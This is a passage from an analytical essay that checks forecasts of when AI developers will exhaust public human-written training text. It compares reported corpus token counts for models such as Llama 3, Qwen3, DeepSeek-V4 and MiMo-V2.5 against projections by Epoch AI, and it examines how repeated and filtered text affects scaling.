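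Raphael also thought that synthetic data and the unused data inside companies would keep a shortage from being a massive constraint. His colleague George Lee described one exhausted pool of data with many others still to use. Musk expected developers to turn to synthetic data too, but he worried about hallucinations, since a model that writes its own training text may be unable to distinguish its real answers from invented ones. Their statements are better evidence that developers would need substitutes than of when the text would run out.

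The forecasters, Villalobos and colleagues, had made the same argument in 2024. They reasoned that as data becomes scarce relative to computing power, developers will spend far more on finding ways around the shortage, and that with so much investment they will probably succeed. They also suggested watching how laboratories divide their spending. Laboratories were spending vastly more on computing than on obtaining data, and the researchers expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

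The researchers predicted that people would solve the problem, but they didn't think it was trivial. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's researchers, described "a serious bottleneck" in an interview carried by Fortune (2024). He said that developers short of data would be unable to scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling was probably the most important way of improving models. At the time, synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding.

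In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It considered four possible limits: electricity, chip production, data, and the unavoidable delays in moving signals during training. Data was the most uncertain of these, according to a summary in The Decoder. If trends continued, laboratories would reach a "data wall" for text around 2029, close to the group's forecast from two months earlier. Images, video and audio could roughly triple the supply, and synthetic data could add much more, though it has difficulties of its own.

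Tripling the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would not provide enough data for the largest runs in the same analysis. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 there would be enough chips for a run of $9 \times 10^{29}$ operations. Compute-optimal training at that scale would take about 1,700 trillion tokens, and the tripled stock would be 900 trillion, about half of that. For such a run, developers would have to rely on synthetic data, more efficient learning, or a larger model trained on relatively little data.

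Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, starts from the premise that scaling up computation is the key to progress, with data and better algorithms among the other crucial factors. In 2026 the group seems to have worried more about computing power. Ten issues of its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, from late May to late August include one on a possible shortage of computing power and another on whether companies can raise the money to pay for it, but none with a title about text. This is only a hint that the group did not see text as the most pressing limit, since it may have written about text elsewhere.

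Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as evidence that better text can make up for having less of it. The institute concentrated on removing duplicates and selecting good text, and trained on substantially fewer tokens than the developers of other leading models. The report describes the results as comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, including a difficult high-school mathematics exam. That description is generous, since the report's own chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1 per cent on the exam and Grok 4 scoring 92.7. But Olmo 3 is a fraction of the size of Grok 4, so careful selection of text clearly helps a great deal.

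The same researchers found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining, which is the best reason to doubt that substitutes have made the forecasts moot. Mixing synthetic and human text can make training several times faster, but the finished model does no better than one trained on human text alone.

More web pages would not fix every shortage of training data. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 to sell training data, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that existing datasets barely cover most economically valuable skills. He expects laboratories to spend more than 100 billion dollars on collecting such data in the coming years. Ho has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, spending on data will rise much as Villalobos and colleagues expected, but the scarce data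 will be records of people doing skilled work.

### How all three could be right

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers may lack quantity (more of the kind of data they already have), quality (better examples of the same skills) or coverage (data about skills missing from their corpus). Epoch AI forecast a shortage of quantity, and its definition of the stock included a minimum standard of quality. Ho is describing a shortage of coverage. OpenMined's examples of hospital records and laboratory results also mostly concern coverage, so its reply doesn't really address the forecast.

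Forethought, a research organisation, also gives an account of 2025 in which each verdict is partly true. It says a limited supply of high-quality internet text held progress back, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. If so, Sutskever was right that pretraining had begun to suffer, and so were people who said progress would continue. The account is also consistent with the 2022 forecasters having greatly underestimated the stock of text, because a shortage can slow a developer long before any corpus contains all the available text.

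The weak point in this argument is that nobody can observe a world with more internet text. Forethought does not measure how much faster progress would have been in that world, and the difference could be anywhere from tiny to large. It also allows that much of what researchers record as better algorithms may have been better data. If so, developers who seemed to manage without more text were partly relying on improvements to the text they had, and it would be too early to say that text had stopped mattering.

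The readings conflict once each becomes a claim about cause. The claim that scarcity drove laboratories to reinforcement learning requires text to have been scarce before they switched. If they switched because the new methods gave more improvement for the money, the switch is not evidence of scarcity. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an explanation of this second kind, attributing the pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to turn computation into performance. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated there that a run of $10^{27}$ operations would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of the year. Such a run, if compute-optimal, would need about 58 trillion tokens, fewer than the 100 trillion unique tokens in Epoch AI's estimate. A shortage of chips could therefore have limited OpenAI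 before a shortage of text did.

How we judge the 2024 forecast also depends on why laboratories made the switch. If they stopped enlarging their corpora because they had better ways to improve their models, the forecast date will pass without a fair test of the prediction. If they stopped because they couldn't find more good text, the forecasters were right about the shortage but expected it to begin too late.

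### Five disputes of fact

Once people say which sense of "run out" they mean, most of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

1. **How fast did the largest corpora grow?** The move from 15 to 36 trillion tokens disposes of the 2022 limit. Whether growth has kept up with the 2.4 times a year in the 2024 forecast is a separate matter, and a slowdown would push the exhaustion date back.
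2. **How large is the stock of usable text?** If it is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, at 100 trillion tokens with repetition included, recent corpora are already a large part of it. At the top of the range, 1,000 trillion, they are a few per cent.
3. **How much of a reported corpus is new human text?** Developers may count synthetic text, several passes over the same pages, or data other than text. The more of these there are in the 36 trillion, the less that figure counts against the forecasts.
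4. **What do the closed laboratories use?** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. If their corpora are much larger than the published ones, Musk and Sutskever may have seen a limit that the public figures do not show.
5. **Why did laboratories turn to synthetic data and reinforcement learning?** A shortage of text, a shortage of chips and the attraction of a better method would all produce the same change of direction, but only a shortage of text would support the forecasters' account of it.

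## Published training corpora compared with the projections

The dispute about how fast the largest corpora grew is the easiest of the five to make progress on, because many developers publish their pretraining token counts and Epoch AI's researchers projected the size of the largest corpus for particular years.

### What developers have reported

The table below gives token counts for well-known models since mid-2023, plus some less famous ones from 2026. The figures up to August 2025 come from a table that Epoch AI compiles, except the DBRX count, which comes from Villalobos and colleagues (2024), and the Llama 4 figures, which come from Meta. The developers published the 2026 figures themselves.

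| Released | Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta | 2 |
| March 2024 | DBRX | Databricks | 12 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | 15 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 18 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 15 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 22, multimodal |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 40, multimodal |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 |
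| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 16 |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 23 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, Pro and Flash | DeepSeek | more than 32 |
| April 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 27 |
| April 2026 | MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 48, all stages |
| August 2026 | Motif 3 | Motif | 12.5 |
| August 2026 | A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 8.2 |
| October 2026 | LLM-jp-4 | LLM-jp | 10.5 |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon 0.9B | K2-Horizon team | 5 |

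The 48 trillion tokens for MiMo-V2.5 are the highest count here and the hardest to interpret, because they cover five stages of training, according to Xiaomi's download page for the model, *MiMo-V2.5*. Xiaomi trained the language model on text, connected it to separate components for images and sound, trained the whole on mixed media, fine-tuned it on examples of tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning. Only the first stage is purely text pretraining, and Xiaomi gives no separate count for it. Xiaomi reported 27 trillion tokens of pretraining for the larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro, released the same month, which may be closer to the amount of text used to train each model.

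The size of Llama 4's training corpus is nearly as unclear. Meta's model card for the smaller model, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Meta's announcement of the models gave the overall mixture as more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Epoch AI lists both models at 30 trillion. Meta may have trained Scout on part of the mixture twice, or "more than 30 trillion" may have meant 40 trillion. Developers often disclose almost nothing about their training data except a token count. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, for example, scores Meta zero on naming its largest public datasets.

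Epoch AI's table also seems to mix words with tokens. It lists DBRX at 9 trillion, while Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens. It lists Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 6.8 trillion, but Nvidia used 9 trillion tokens. Both entries are three quarters of the token count, as they would be if tokens had been converted to words at three words per four tokens. The entries for Llama 3 and Qwen3 are clearly in tokens.

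Even two counts in tokens may not be comparable, because tokenizers divide text differently. Motif 3, a Korean model, has its own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. *Motif 3* (2026) calculates that the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a small vocabulary, so the same text takes up more tokens. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), its developers lengthened one of their training passages from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens to compensate. A difference of a fifth or a quarter between two corpora can therefore be partly or wholly due to their tokenizers. That is too small to affect a comparison between 2 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, but it could easily account for much of the difference between 36 trillion and 48 trillion.

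The table is incomplete. It omits Xiaomi's successor to MiMo-V2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 models, either of which may have used more text. It also omits Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because Kimi (2026) gave no token count at the July launch and left training details to a later technical report. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI lists at 150 trillion tokens, is missing too. OpenAI published no token count, and Epoch AI appears to have calculated its figure from an estimate of the computation used.

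The models from the second half of 2026 have much smaller corpora than the leaders. Most come from smaller teams with less computing power, so they provide little evidence about the largest corpora, but they show that a developer can still publish a new model trained on less text than Llama 3. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the Japanese model on 6.3 trillion tokens of broad text and then on 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code.

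According to an appendix in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the A.X K2 team prepared about 8 trillion tokens for the first stage of training but used only the first 6.4 trillion, so they did not stop because they had run out of text.

### The 2022 forecast

The trend that Villalobos and colleagues found in 2022 started from about 2.5 trillion tokens in October of that year and doubled every 15.8 months. By April 2025, 30 months later, the largest corpus should have reached

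$$2.5 \times 2^{30/15.8} \approx 9.3 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

In April 2025, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3, almost four times the trend projection for that month. The projection was already too low a year earlier, when it was 5.5 trillion tokens and Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3.

The forecast date was much more accurate, at least as a date for when the largest corpus would reach a certain size. The researchers' median estimate of the high-quality stock was about 11 trillion tokens. The median dates in their two projections for the largest corpus to reach that size were early February and the start of July 2024. Databricks released DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, between those dates, on 27 March, and Meta released Llama 3 three weeks later.

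It is unclear how much credit the forecast deserves. Extrapolating the historical trend alone would have put the date in the summer of 2025. The largest corpus reached that point earlier because corpora grew about threefold a year from October 2022, instead of 1.7-fold. The full model also gave an earlier date, but not necessarily for the same reason.

The projected slowdown in corpus growth did not happen. In both 2022 projections, the researchers capped the size of a corpus at the size of the stock, so once a corpus reached the cap it could grow only as fast as people produced new text. For high-quality text, they assumed that rate was 4 to 5 per cent a year. At that pace, a corpus of 11 trillion tokens in 2022 would have grown to about 13 trillion by April 2026. Developers had reported corpora of 18 trillion tokens by September 2024 and 36 trillion by April 2025.

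The upper end of the projection's 90 per cent interval for the stock was about 21 trillion tokens. The corpora for Llama 4 and Qwen3 were both larger, so the projection failed even at the top of its range.

In their summary of the 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues described the stock they were estimating as English text. Qwen3 is multilingual, so its full training corpus is not directly comparable with their estimate. About 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. If Qwen3's corpus had the same share, about 16 trillion of its 36 trillion tokens would be English, which is more than the median estimate of the stock but less than the top of the interval.

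Counting only English text makes the forecast's error smaller but does not eliminate it. Llama 3's corpus would still exceed the median stock if at least three quarters of it was English, and even A.X K2, a Korean model, used 73 per cent English in its first stage. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock from what developers put into their corpora. If developers could double a corpus by adding other languages, those languages were also part of the stock that mattered for the slowdown.

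The other claims from 2022 are still open. The researchers expected the low-quality stock to run out between 2030 and 2050, and their median estimate of its size was about 930 trillion tokens, with a lower bound of 86 trillion. Even MiMo-V2.5's count is not much more than half of the lower bound. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, which is still fourteen years away. Whatever happens, a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 20 per cent was the right number.

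### The 2024 projection

The next table compares the 2024 paper's trend, growth of 2.4 times a year, with the largest published counts. Each year's range comes from the researchers' interval for the growth rate, 1.9 to 3.0.

| Year | Projected (trillions) | Range from the growth rate | Largest published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | starting point | 18 (Qwen2.5) |
| 2025 | 24 | 19 to 30 | 36 (Qwen3), 40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
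| 2026 | 58 | 36 to 90 | 32 (DeepSeek-V4), 48 (MiMo-V2.5) |
| 2027 | 138 | 69 to 270 | |
| 2028 | 332 | 130 to 810 | |

In 2025, developers exceeded the top of the projected range, mostly because the projection started too low rather than because corpora grew faster than 2.4 times a year. Its starting point of 10 trillion tokens was already too low when the paper came out in June 2024, because Meta had released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in April. Multiplying 15 trillion by 2.4 gives 36 trillion, exactly the figure Alibaba reported a year after Llama 3's release.

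Growth slowed the following year. Had the largest corpus grown 2.4 times again, it would have reached about 86 trillion tokens in April 2026. DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion for each of its V4 models, slightly less than Qwen3, and Xiaomi reported 48 trillion across all stages of training. The largest corpus grew by a third in twelve months if one counts Xiaomi's figure, and otherwise didn't grow.

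The shortfall is smaller against the official line, which starts from the lower figure of 10 trillion. The 48 trillion tokens of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 fall within the range for 2026, and DeepSeek's 32 trillion are just below it. The comparison also depends on the month. If the 10 trillion belongs to June 2024, the line stood at just over 50 trillion at the end of April 2026, and MiMo-V2.5 was only slightly below it. By November the line had passed 80 trillion, and none of the later models in the table came close to that.

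The published corpora were larger than projected in 2025 and are probably smaller than projected in 2026. The 2026 comparison is uncertain because any of the missing models could have a corpus large enough to match the projection. That would take 60 trillion tokens, only a quarter more than Xiaomi's total.

A shortage of chips, or a better use for them, could have caused the pause, as could the shortage of text forecast in 2022. If text was the cause, the slowdown came two years later than forecast and at three or four times the projected corpus size.

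### Why estimates of growth differ

Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, well above the 2024 paper's estimate of 2.4 and outside that estimate's interval. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 37 trillion in 2025 and 137 trillion in 2026. Alibaba nearly matched the 2025 figure, but no published corpus has approached the 2026 figure. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a growth rate depends heavily on which models are included.

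One can get almost any rate between 1.3 and 5 by choosing different models from the same record:

| From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system, September 2016 (0.39 trillion) | Qwen3, April 2025 (36 trillion) | 1.7 times |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (0.37 trillion) | Qwen3, April 2025 (36 trillion) | 2.5 times |
| Llama 2, July 2023 (2 trillion) | Qwen3, April 2025 (36 trillion) | 5.1 times |
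| Llama 3, April 2024 (15 trillion) | Qwen3, April 2025 (36 trillion) | 2.3 times |
| Llama 3, April 2024 (15 trillion) | MiMo-V2.5, April 2026 (48 trillion) | 1.8 times |
| Qwen3, April 2025 (36 trillion) | MiMo-V2.5, April 2026 (48 trillion) | 1.3 times |

Google trained its 2016 translation system on slightly more data than OpenAI used for GPT-3 nearly four years later, so measuring from 2016 lowers the growth rate by including several years of almost no growth. Measuring from Llama 2 raises the rate, because Meta's corpus was not the largest at the time. Epoch AI lists Google's PaLM 2, released two months earlier, at 2.7 trillion.

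These are rates for individual pairs of models. Researchers who estimate a trend usually fit a line through many models, which describes the typical model in the sample rather than the largest. In Epoch AI's table, nine models from 2015 to 2020 were each trained on only 930,000 words. They were academic experiments on what was evidently a standard test collection. By 2024 the table no longer included such models, and nearly every language model in it was trained on trillions of words or tokens. The typical dataset therefore grew enormously, partly because people were recording a different kind of model. The largest dataset, which is the one that matters for running out of text, grew much more slowly because it was already large in 2016.

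This probably explains much of why 3.7 is so much higher than the growth in the record. The 2024 paper fitted its trend to about 80 models. Epoch AI's current table is more than twice as long and runs to August 2025, so it also includes the burst of growth from 2023 to early 2025.

An individual developer's training corpus can also grow faster than the record because it starts out smaller. Alibaba went from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen-72B in November 2023 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 seventeen months later, a twelvefold increase. Much of this was catching up, since Meta was at 15 trillion for part of that time. DeepSeek was already close to the record with V3, and took sixteen months to go from 15 trillion to a little over 32 trillion. That is growth of about 1.8 times a year, the same rate as the record between Llama 3 and MiMo-V2.5.

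Growth in the largest published corpus is the right measure for judging the exhaustion date, but it is also the noisiest because a single release can change it. Neither the fast year to April 2025 nor the slow year after it should count for much alone. Over the two years together, the largest corpus grew by a factor of 1.8 a year using Xiaomi's full total, or about 1.5 using DeepSeek's.

### Overtraining by a factor of 100

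The 2024 paper projected that text could run out as early as 2025 if developers overtrained their largest models a hundredfold, to 2,000 tokens per parameter. No published run came close to 300 trillion tokens in 2025, although more than one model has reached the assumed ratio.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Multiple of 20, by active parameters | Multiple of 20, by total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
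| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 5 | 285 | 233 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 48 | 160 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 | 123 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36 | 82 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 | 33 | 1 |

Training on many tokens per parameter uses up the stock of text only if the model is also large. The smallest K2-Horizon model was trained on far more tokens per parameter than the scenario called for, but this took only 5 trillion tokens because the model has fewer than a billion parameters, not counting those that handle its vocabulary.

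The other four models are sparse, using only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear what counts as overtraining. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro at exactly the Chinchilla ratio if all 1.6 trillion parameters are counted, but overtrained it 33-fold if only the 49 billion active ones are. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio from models that use every parameter for every token, so there is no obvious reason to prefer either count.

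Only a model's active parameters count toward its training computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, Alibaba used $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train Qwen3, about an eighth of what Meta had used for the largest Llama 3 model a year earlier, in 2024. A compute-optimal run with Qwen3's number of operations would need about 4 trillion tokens, but Alibaba used 36 trillion. By the usual formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed about $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, only a quarter of Meta's figure.

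Developers enlarged the published corpora mainly by training models with few active parameters on a great deal of text. In the forecasters' compute-based projection, corpora instead grew because the largest runs used ever more computation. The published figures matched the projected growth in 2025, but for a different reason, so they are a poor test of that half of the forecast.

Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025, is the closest thing to a test. Epoch AI puts its training at $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and 30 trillion tokens, which implies about 290 billion active parameters and about 100 tokens per parameter. That is overtraining by a factor of 5. The 2024 paper's projected date of 2027 assumes this level of overtraining, and also that the largest training runs keep growing as the researchers expected.

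The largest training run of 2028 was projected to use $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, almost a thousand times as many as Behemoth. To reach that figure by the end of 2028, published runs would have to grow more than sixfold every year from April 2025. Nothing in the published record for 2026 suggests growth that fast. However, the table has few entries for the closed laboratories, and their runs may be much larger.

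### The growth still required

Suppose that DeepSeek's corpus, at about 33 trillion tokens, was the largest in April 2026. For a corpus to reach 300 trillion by the end of 2028, it would have to grow ninefold in two years and eight months, or

$$\left(\frac{300}{33}\right)^{1/2.67} \approx 2.3$$

times a year. To reach it by the end of 2032, the last year of the forecasters' 80 per cent interval, it would need to grow only 1.4 times a year. The next table repeats the calculation for a start from Xiaomi's 48 trillion and for the two ends of the researchers' range for the effective stock.

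| Effective stock (trillions) | By end of 2028, from 33 | By end of 2028, from 48 | By end of 2032, from 33 | By end of 2032, from 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The middle row is calculated with a constant stock. In the 2024 paper's projection, however, the stock grows to about 400 trillion tokens by 2028. To match that by then, training corpora would have to grow about 2.5 times a year from the size of DeepSeek's.

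The median date therefore still requires corpora to grow about as fast as the historical trend, which they did between Llama 3 and Qwen3 but have not done since. The required rate rises each month that nobody publishes a larger corpus. If the record were still 48 trillion tokens in mid-November 2026, the largest corpus would need to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year to reach 300 trillion by the end of 2028, or about 2.8 a year if the record were 33 trillion.

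The 2027 date, which assumes fivefold overtraining, is less likely to prove right. Even starting from Xiaomi's total, corpora would have had to triple each year from April 2026 to meet it. By mid-November, the required growth had risen to about fivefold a year.

A corpus could grow much more slowly and still reach 300 trillion tokens by the end of the interval. The record grew 1.8 times a year over the two years from Llama 3 to MiMo-V2.5. At that pace, a corpus would reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2029, and at the slower pace from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, it would do so in late 2031. Both dates are later than the median but within the interval. If the past year's pause in growth continues, corpora may not reach that size within the interval at all.

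The row for 100 trillion tokens also roughly matches the number of unique tokens behind the central estimate of 300 trillion. A developer that trained on 33 to 48 trillion unique tokens of public text would therefore already have used a third to a half of the usable supply. It would need only one or two more doublings of its dataset to use all of it, which is far less growth than the forecasters' chart suggests. This applies only if the reported tokens are unique and written by people, which the reported total alone doesn't establish.

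### Scoring the claims

The verdicts "held" and "failed" in this table are based only on published corpora. "Open" means that the deadline has not passed or that the published figures are not enough to tell whether the forecast held.

| Forecast | Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The largest corpus reaches about 11 trillion tokens before 2026, most likely in 2024 | Held | DBRX had 12 trillion in March 2024 and Llama 3 had 15 trillion in April |
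| 2022 | Corpora stop growing quickly once they reach the high-quality stock | Failed | The largest count tripled between DBRX and Qwen3 |
| 2022 | On the historical trend, the largest corpus has about 9 trillion tokens in April 2025 | Failed | Qwen3 had 36 trillion |
| 2022 | Low-quality text lasts until between 2030 and 2050 | Open | The largest count is below the bottom of the estimated stock |
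| 2022 | There is a 20 per cent chance that lack of data significantly slows the growth of training compute by 2040 | Open | The deadline is fourteen years away |
| 2024 | Corpora grow 2.4 times a year, from 2024 to 2025 | Held | Llama 3 to Qwen3 fits almost exactly, though the starting point of 10 trillion was too low |
| 2024 | The largest corpus has about 58 trillion tokens in 2026 | Open, running behind | DeepSeek-V4 had 32 trillion and MiMo-V2.5 had 48 trillion over all stages |
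| 2024 | With hundredfold overtraining, one run uses the whole stock by 2025 | Failed as a date | Small and sparse models reached the ratio, but no published run approached 300 trillion tokens |
| 2024 | With fivefold overtraining, one run uses the whole stock by 2027 | Open, unlikely | Corpora would have to grow about fivefold a year from November 2026 |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations in 2028 | Open | The largest published run in Epoch AI's table used about a thousandth of that |
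| 2024 | One run uses the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028 | Open | The median needs growth of 2.0 to 2.3 times a year from April 2026, and the end of 2032 needs 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 2024 | Public human text alone cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade | Open | The decade has more than three years left |

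## Whether the stock of usable text was estimated correctly

The 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 can be a small or a large share of the available text, depending on how the stock is defined. The stocks in this table are all derived from estimates that Villalobos and colleagues made in 2024.

| Stock | Size (trillions of tokens) | Qwen3's corpus as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text of the indexed web | 510 | 7 per cent |
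| Effective stock, with repetition counted | 300 | 12 per cent |
| Unique text left after filtering | 51 to 204 | 18 to 71 per cent |

The last row, 51 to 204 trillion tokens, is 10 to 40 per cent of 510 trillion, the share of web text that the researchers thought developers could use. It is the most relevant estimate if "exhaustion" means running short of new text, because the 510 trillion tokens include spam and other pages that no developer would want, and the 300 trillion include second and third passes over the same pages. If corpora grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, a corpus of 36 trillion tokens would reach 51 trillion in about five months, 204 trillion in about two years and 300 trillion in almost two and a half years.

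These shares probably overstate how much of the stock Alibaba used, because they count all of Qwen3's tokens as unique text that people wrote and put on the public web. The size of the stock is also uncertain, but other researchers have since produced considerable evidence about the forecasters' allowances for filtering and repetition.

### Why the 2022 estimate was too low

For the 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues looked at what developers had put into three well-known training collections. They then estimated how much text there was in digitized books, scientific papers and public code repositories, and assumed that these sources would make up 30 to 50 per cent of any high-quality corpus. The amount of text in these sources therefore limited the size of the whole corpus. If they held 3.6 trillion words and had to make up 40 per cent of the corpus, it couldn't exceed 9 trillion words,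 however many good web pages there were.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested whether a good corpus needed curated sources. They built RefinedWeb entirely from Common Crawl, and blocked Wikipedia and other common curated sources so that these couldn't account for the result. They also blocked adult and fraudulent sites, extracted the main text of each page, and discarded pages that weren't in English, which left 48 per cent of the documents. Simple rules against spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as navigation buttons reduced this to 23 per cent. Removing duplicates then cut the remainder by about half.

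The researchers trained models that differed only in their training text and tested them on six tasks. With a billion parameters and 27 billion tokens, the model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 56.2 per cent, and the one trained on The Pile, a public collection made up mostly of curated sources, averaged 53.4. With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the scores were 59.8 and 57.9. RefinedWeb's advantage depended on filtering and deduplication, because the smaller model scored only 52.7 when trained on the same web text before those steps.

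They then trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. These matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models, whose training mixture was private and partly curated. A control model trained on The Pile for just as long did worse, so the training software was probably not the main reason for the result.

The experiment used small models and found small margins. C4, an older collection of web text, came within half a point of RefinedWeb in the first comparison. But the 2022 assumption fails even if web text is only as good as curated text. The experiment also did not show that curated text is useless. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the developers of the later Falcon models still used 16 per cent curated text in a mixture of 3.5 trillion tokens. At that share, the 3.6 trillion words in the example above would be enough for a corpus of 22.5 trillion words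 instead of 9 trillion.

Penedo and colleagues removed the reason for limiting the amount of web text, but their dataset, RefinedWeb, came to only about 5 trillion tokens. That is less than half of the 11 trillion in the 2022 estimate and far less than the 100 trillion unique tokens that the later forecast implies.

### How much repeated text is worth

The 2024 forecast counts each unique token about three times. The main evidence for doing so comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion unique tokens in a single pass, and another of the same size on 44 billion unique tokens in four passes. The second model's error was only 0.5 per cent higher. They also found no significant difference in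 scores on language tasks for up to about four passes.

From these runs, they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated corpus is worth:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$, estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repeated tokens lose their value. A trillion tokens read four times are worth 3.7 trillion fresh ones. Read sixteen times, they are worth 10.5 trillion, and no number of passes makes them worth more than 16 trillion. Reaching the forecasters' cap of 5 times the unique tokens takes between five and six passes, and reaching the factor of 3 behind their central estimate takes just over three.

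Under this formula, an extra pass always helps at least a little, but later work has contradicted this. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen some heavily repeated runs get worse partway through training, and they left most of these out when they fitted the formula. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens repeatedly until the models began to get worse. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the passages it has seen so closely that it predicts new ones less well. Much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages overfitting, made more repetition useful. With the best settings, the two smaller of their four models did best with 16 passes and the two larger with 8.

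Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm to the formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with repeated tokens counted as if they were fresh. The last term penalizes overfitting and rises with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. $P$ measures how easily a given training method overfits. Even this simple version fitted the results much better than the 2023 formula, including those that Muennighoff and colleagues had published. In a fuller version, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

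Lovelace and colleagues also compared the new formula with the 2023 one by training the model that each predicted would be best for 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The 2023 formula gave 500 million parameters and seven passes over the data, and the new one gave 700 million parameters and five passes. The second model predicted text better, with a perplexity of 22.9 against 23.9 (lower is better). They also found that strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 per cent.

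*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026) makes the same objection to a law in which repetition always helps. Experiments in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026) suggest that developers who repeat a corpus should process less text between adjustments to the model.

The later studies do little to weaken the factor of 3, because they found harm mainly after many more passes, or in models with far more parameters per unique token than a frontier model would have. A compute-optimal model trained for three passes over 100 trillion unique tokens would have 15 trillion parameters, or 0.15 per unique token. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for four passes had 0.2 per unique token, which is closer to that ratio than the 2 and 2.8 of the two models that Lovelace and colleagues compared.

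The remaining doubt is about scale, because that model was about 1,700 times smaller than the hypothetical one. Lovelace and colleagues could not confirm that their results hold at the largest scales. Penedo and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that models with over 100 billion parameters may be sensitive to even a few passes over the same text.

Better methods could instead make the factor too low. Kim and colleagues combined strong weight decay with averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this combination would need 5.17 times less text than the usual approach, which already included repetition. If that held for the largest corpora, it would postpone the exhaustion date by just under two years at the historical rate of growth. But they measured the gain at 200 million tokens, and their prediction that it persists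 in larger corpora is an extrapolation.

### What open datasets have extracted from Common Crawl

The filtering factor is easier to check because several teams have published how much English text they extracted from Common Crawl. The archive consists of separate crawls, and a page that stays online can appear in dozens of them. How much usable text a team finds therefore depends heavily on how it treats copies.

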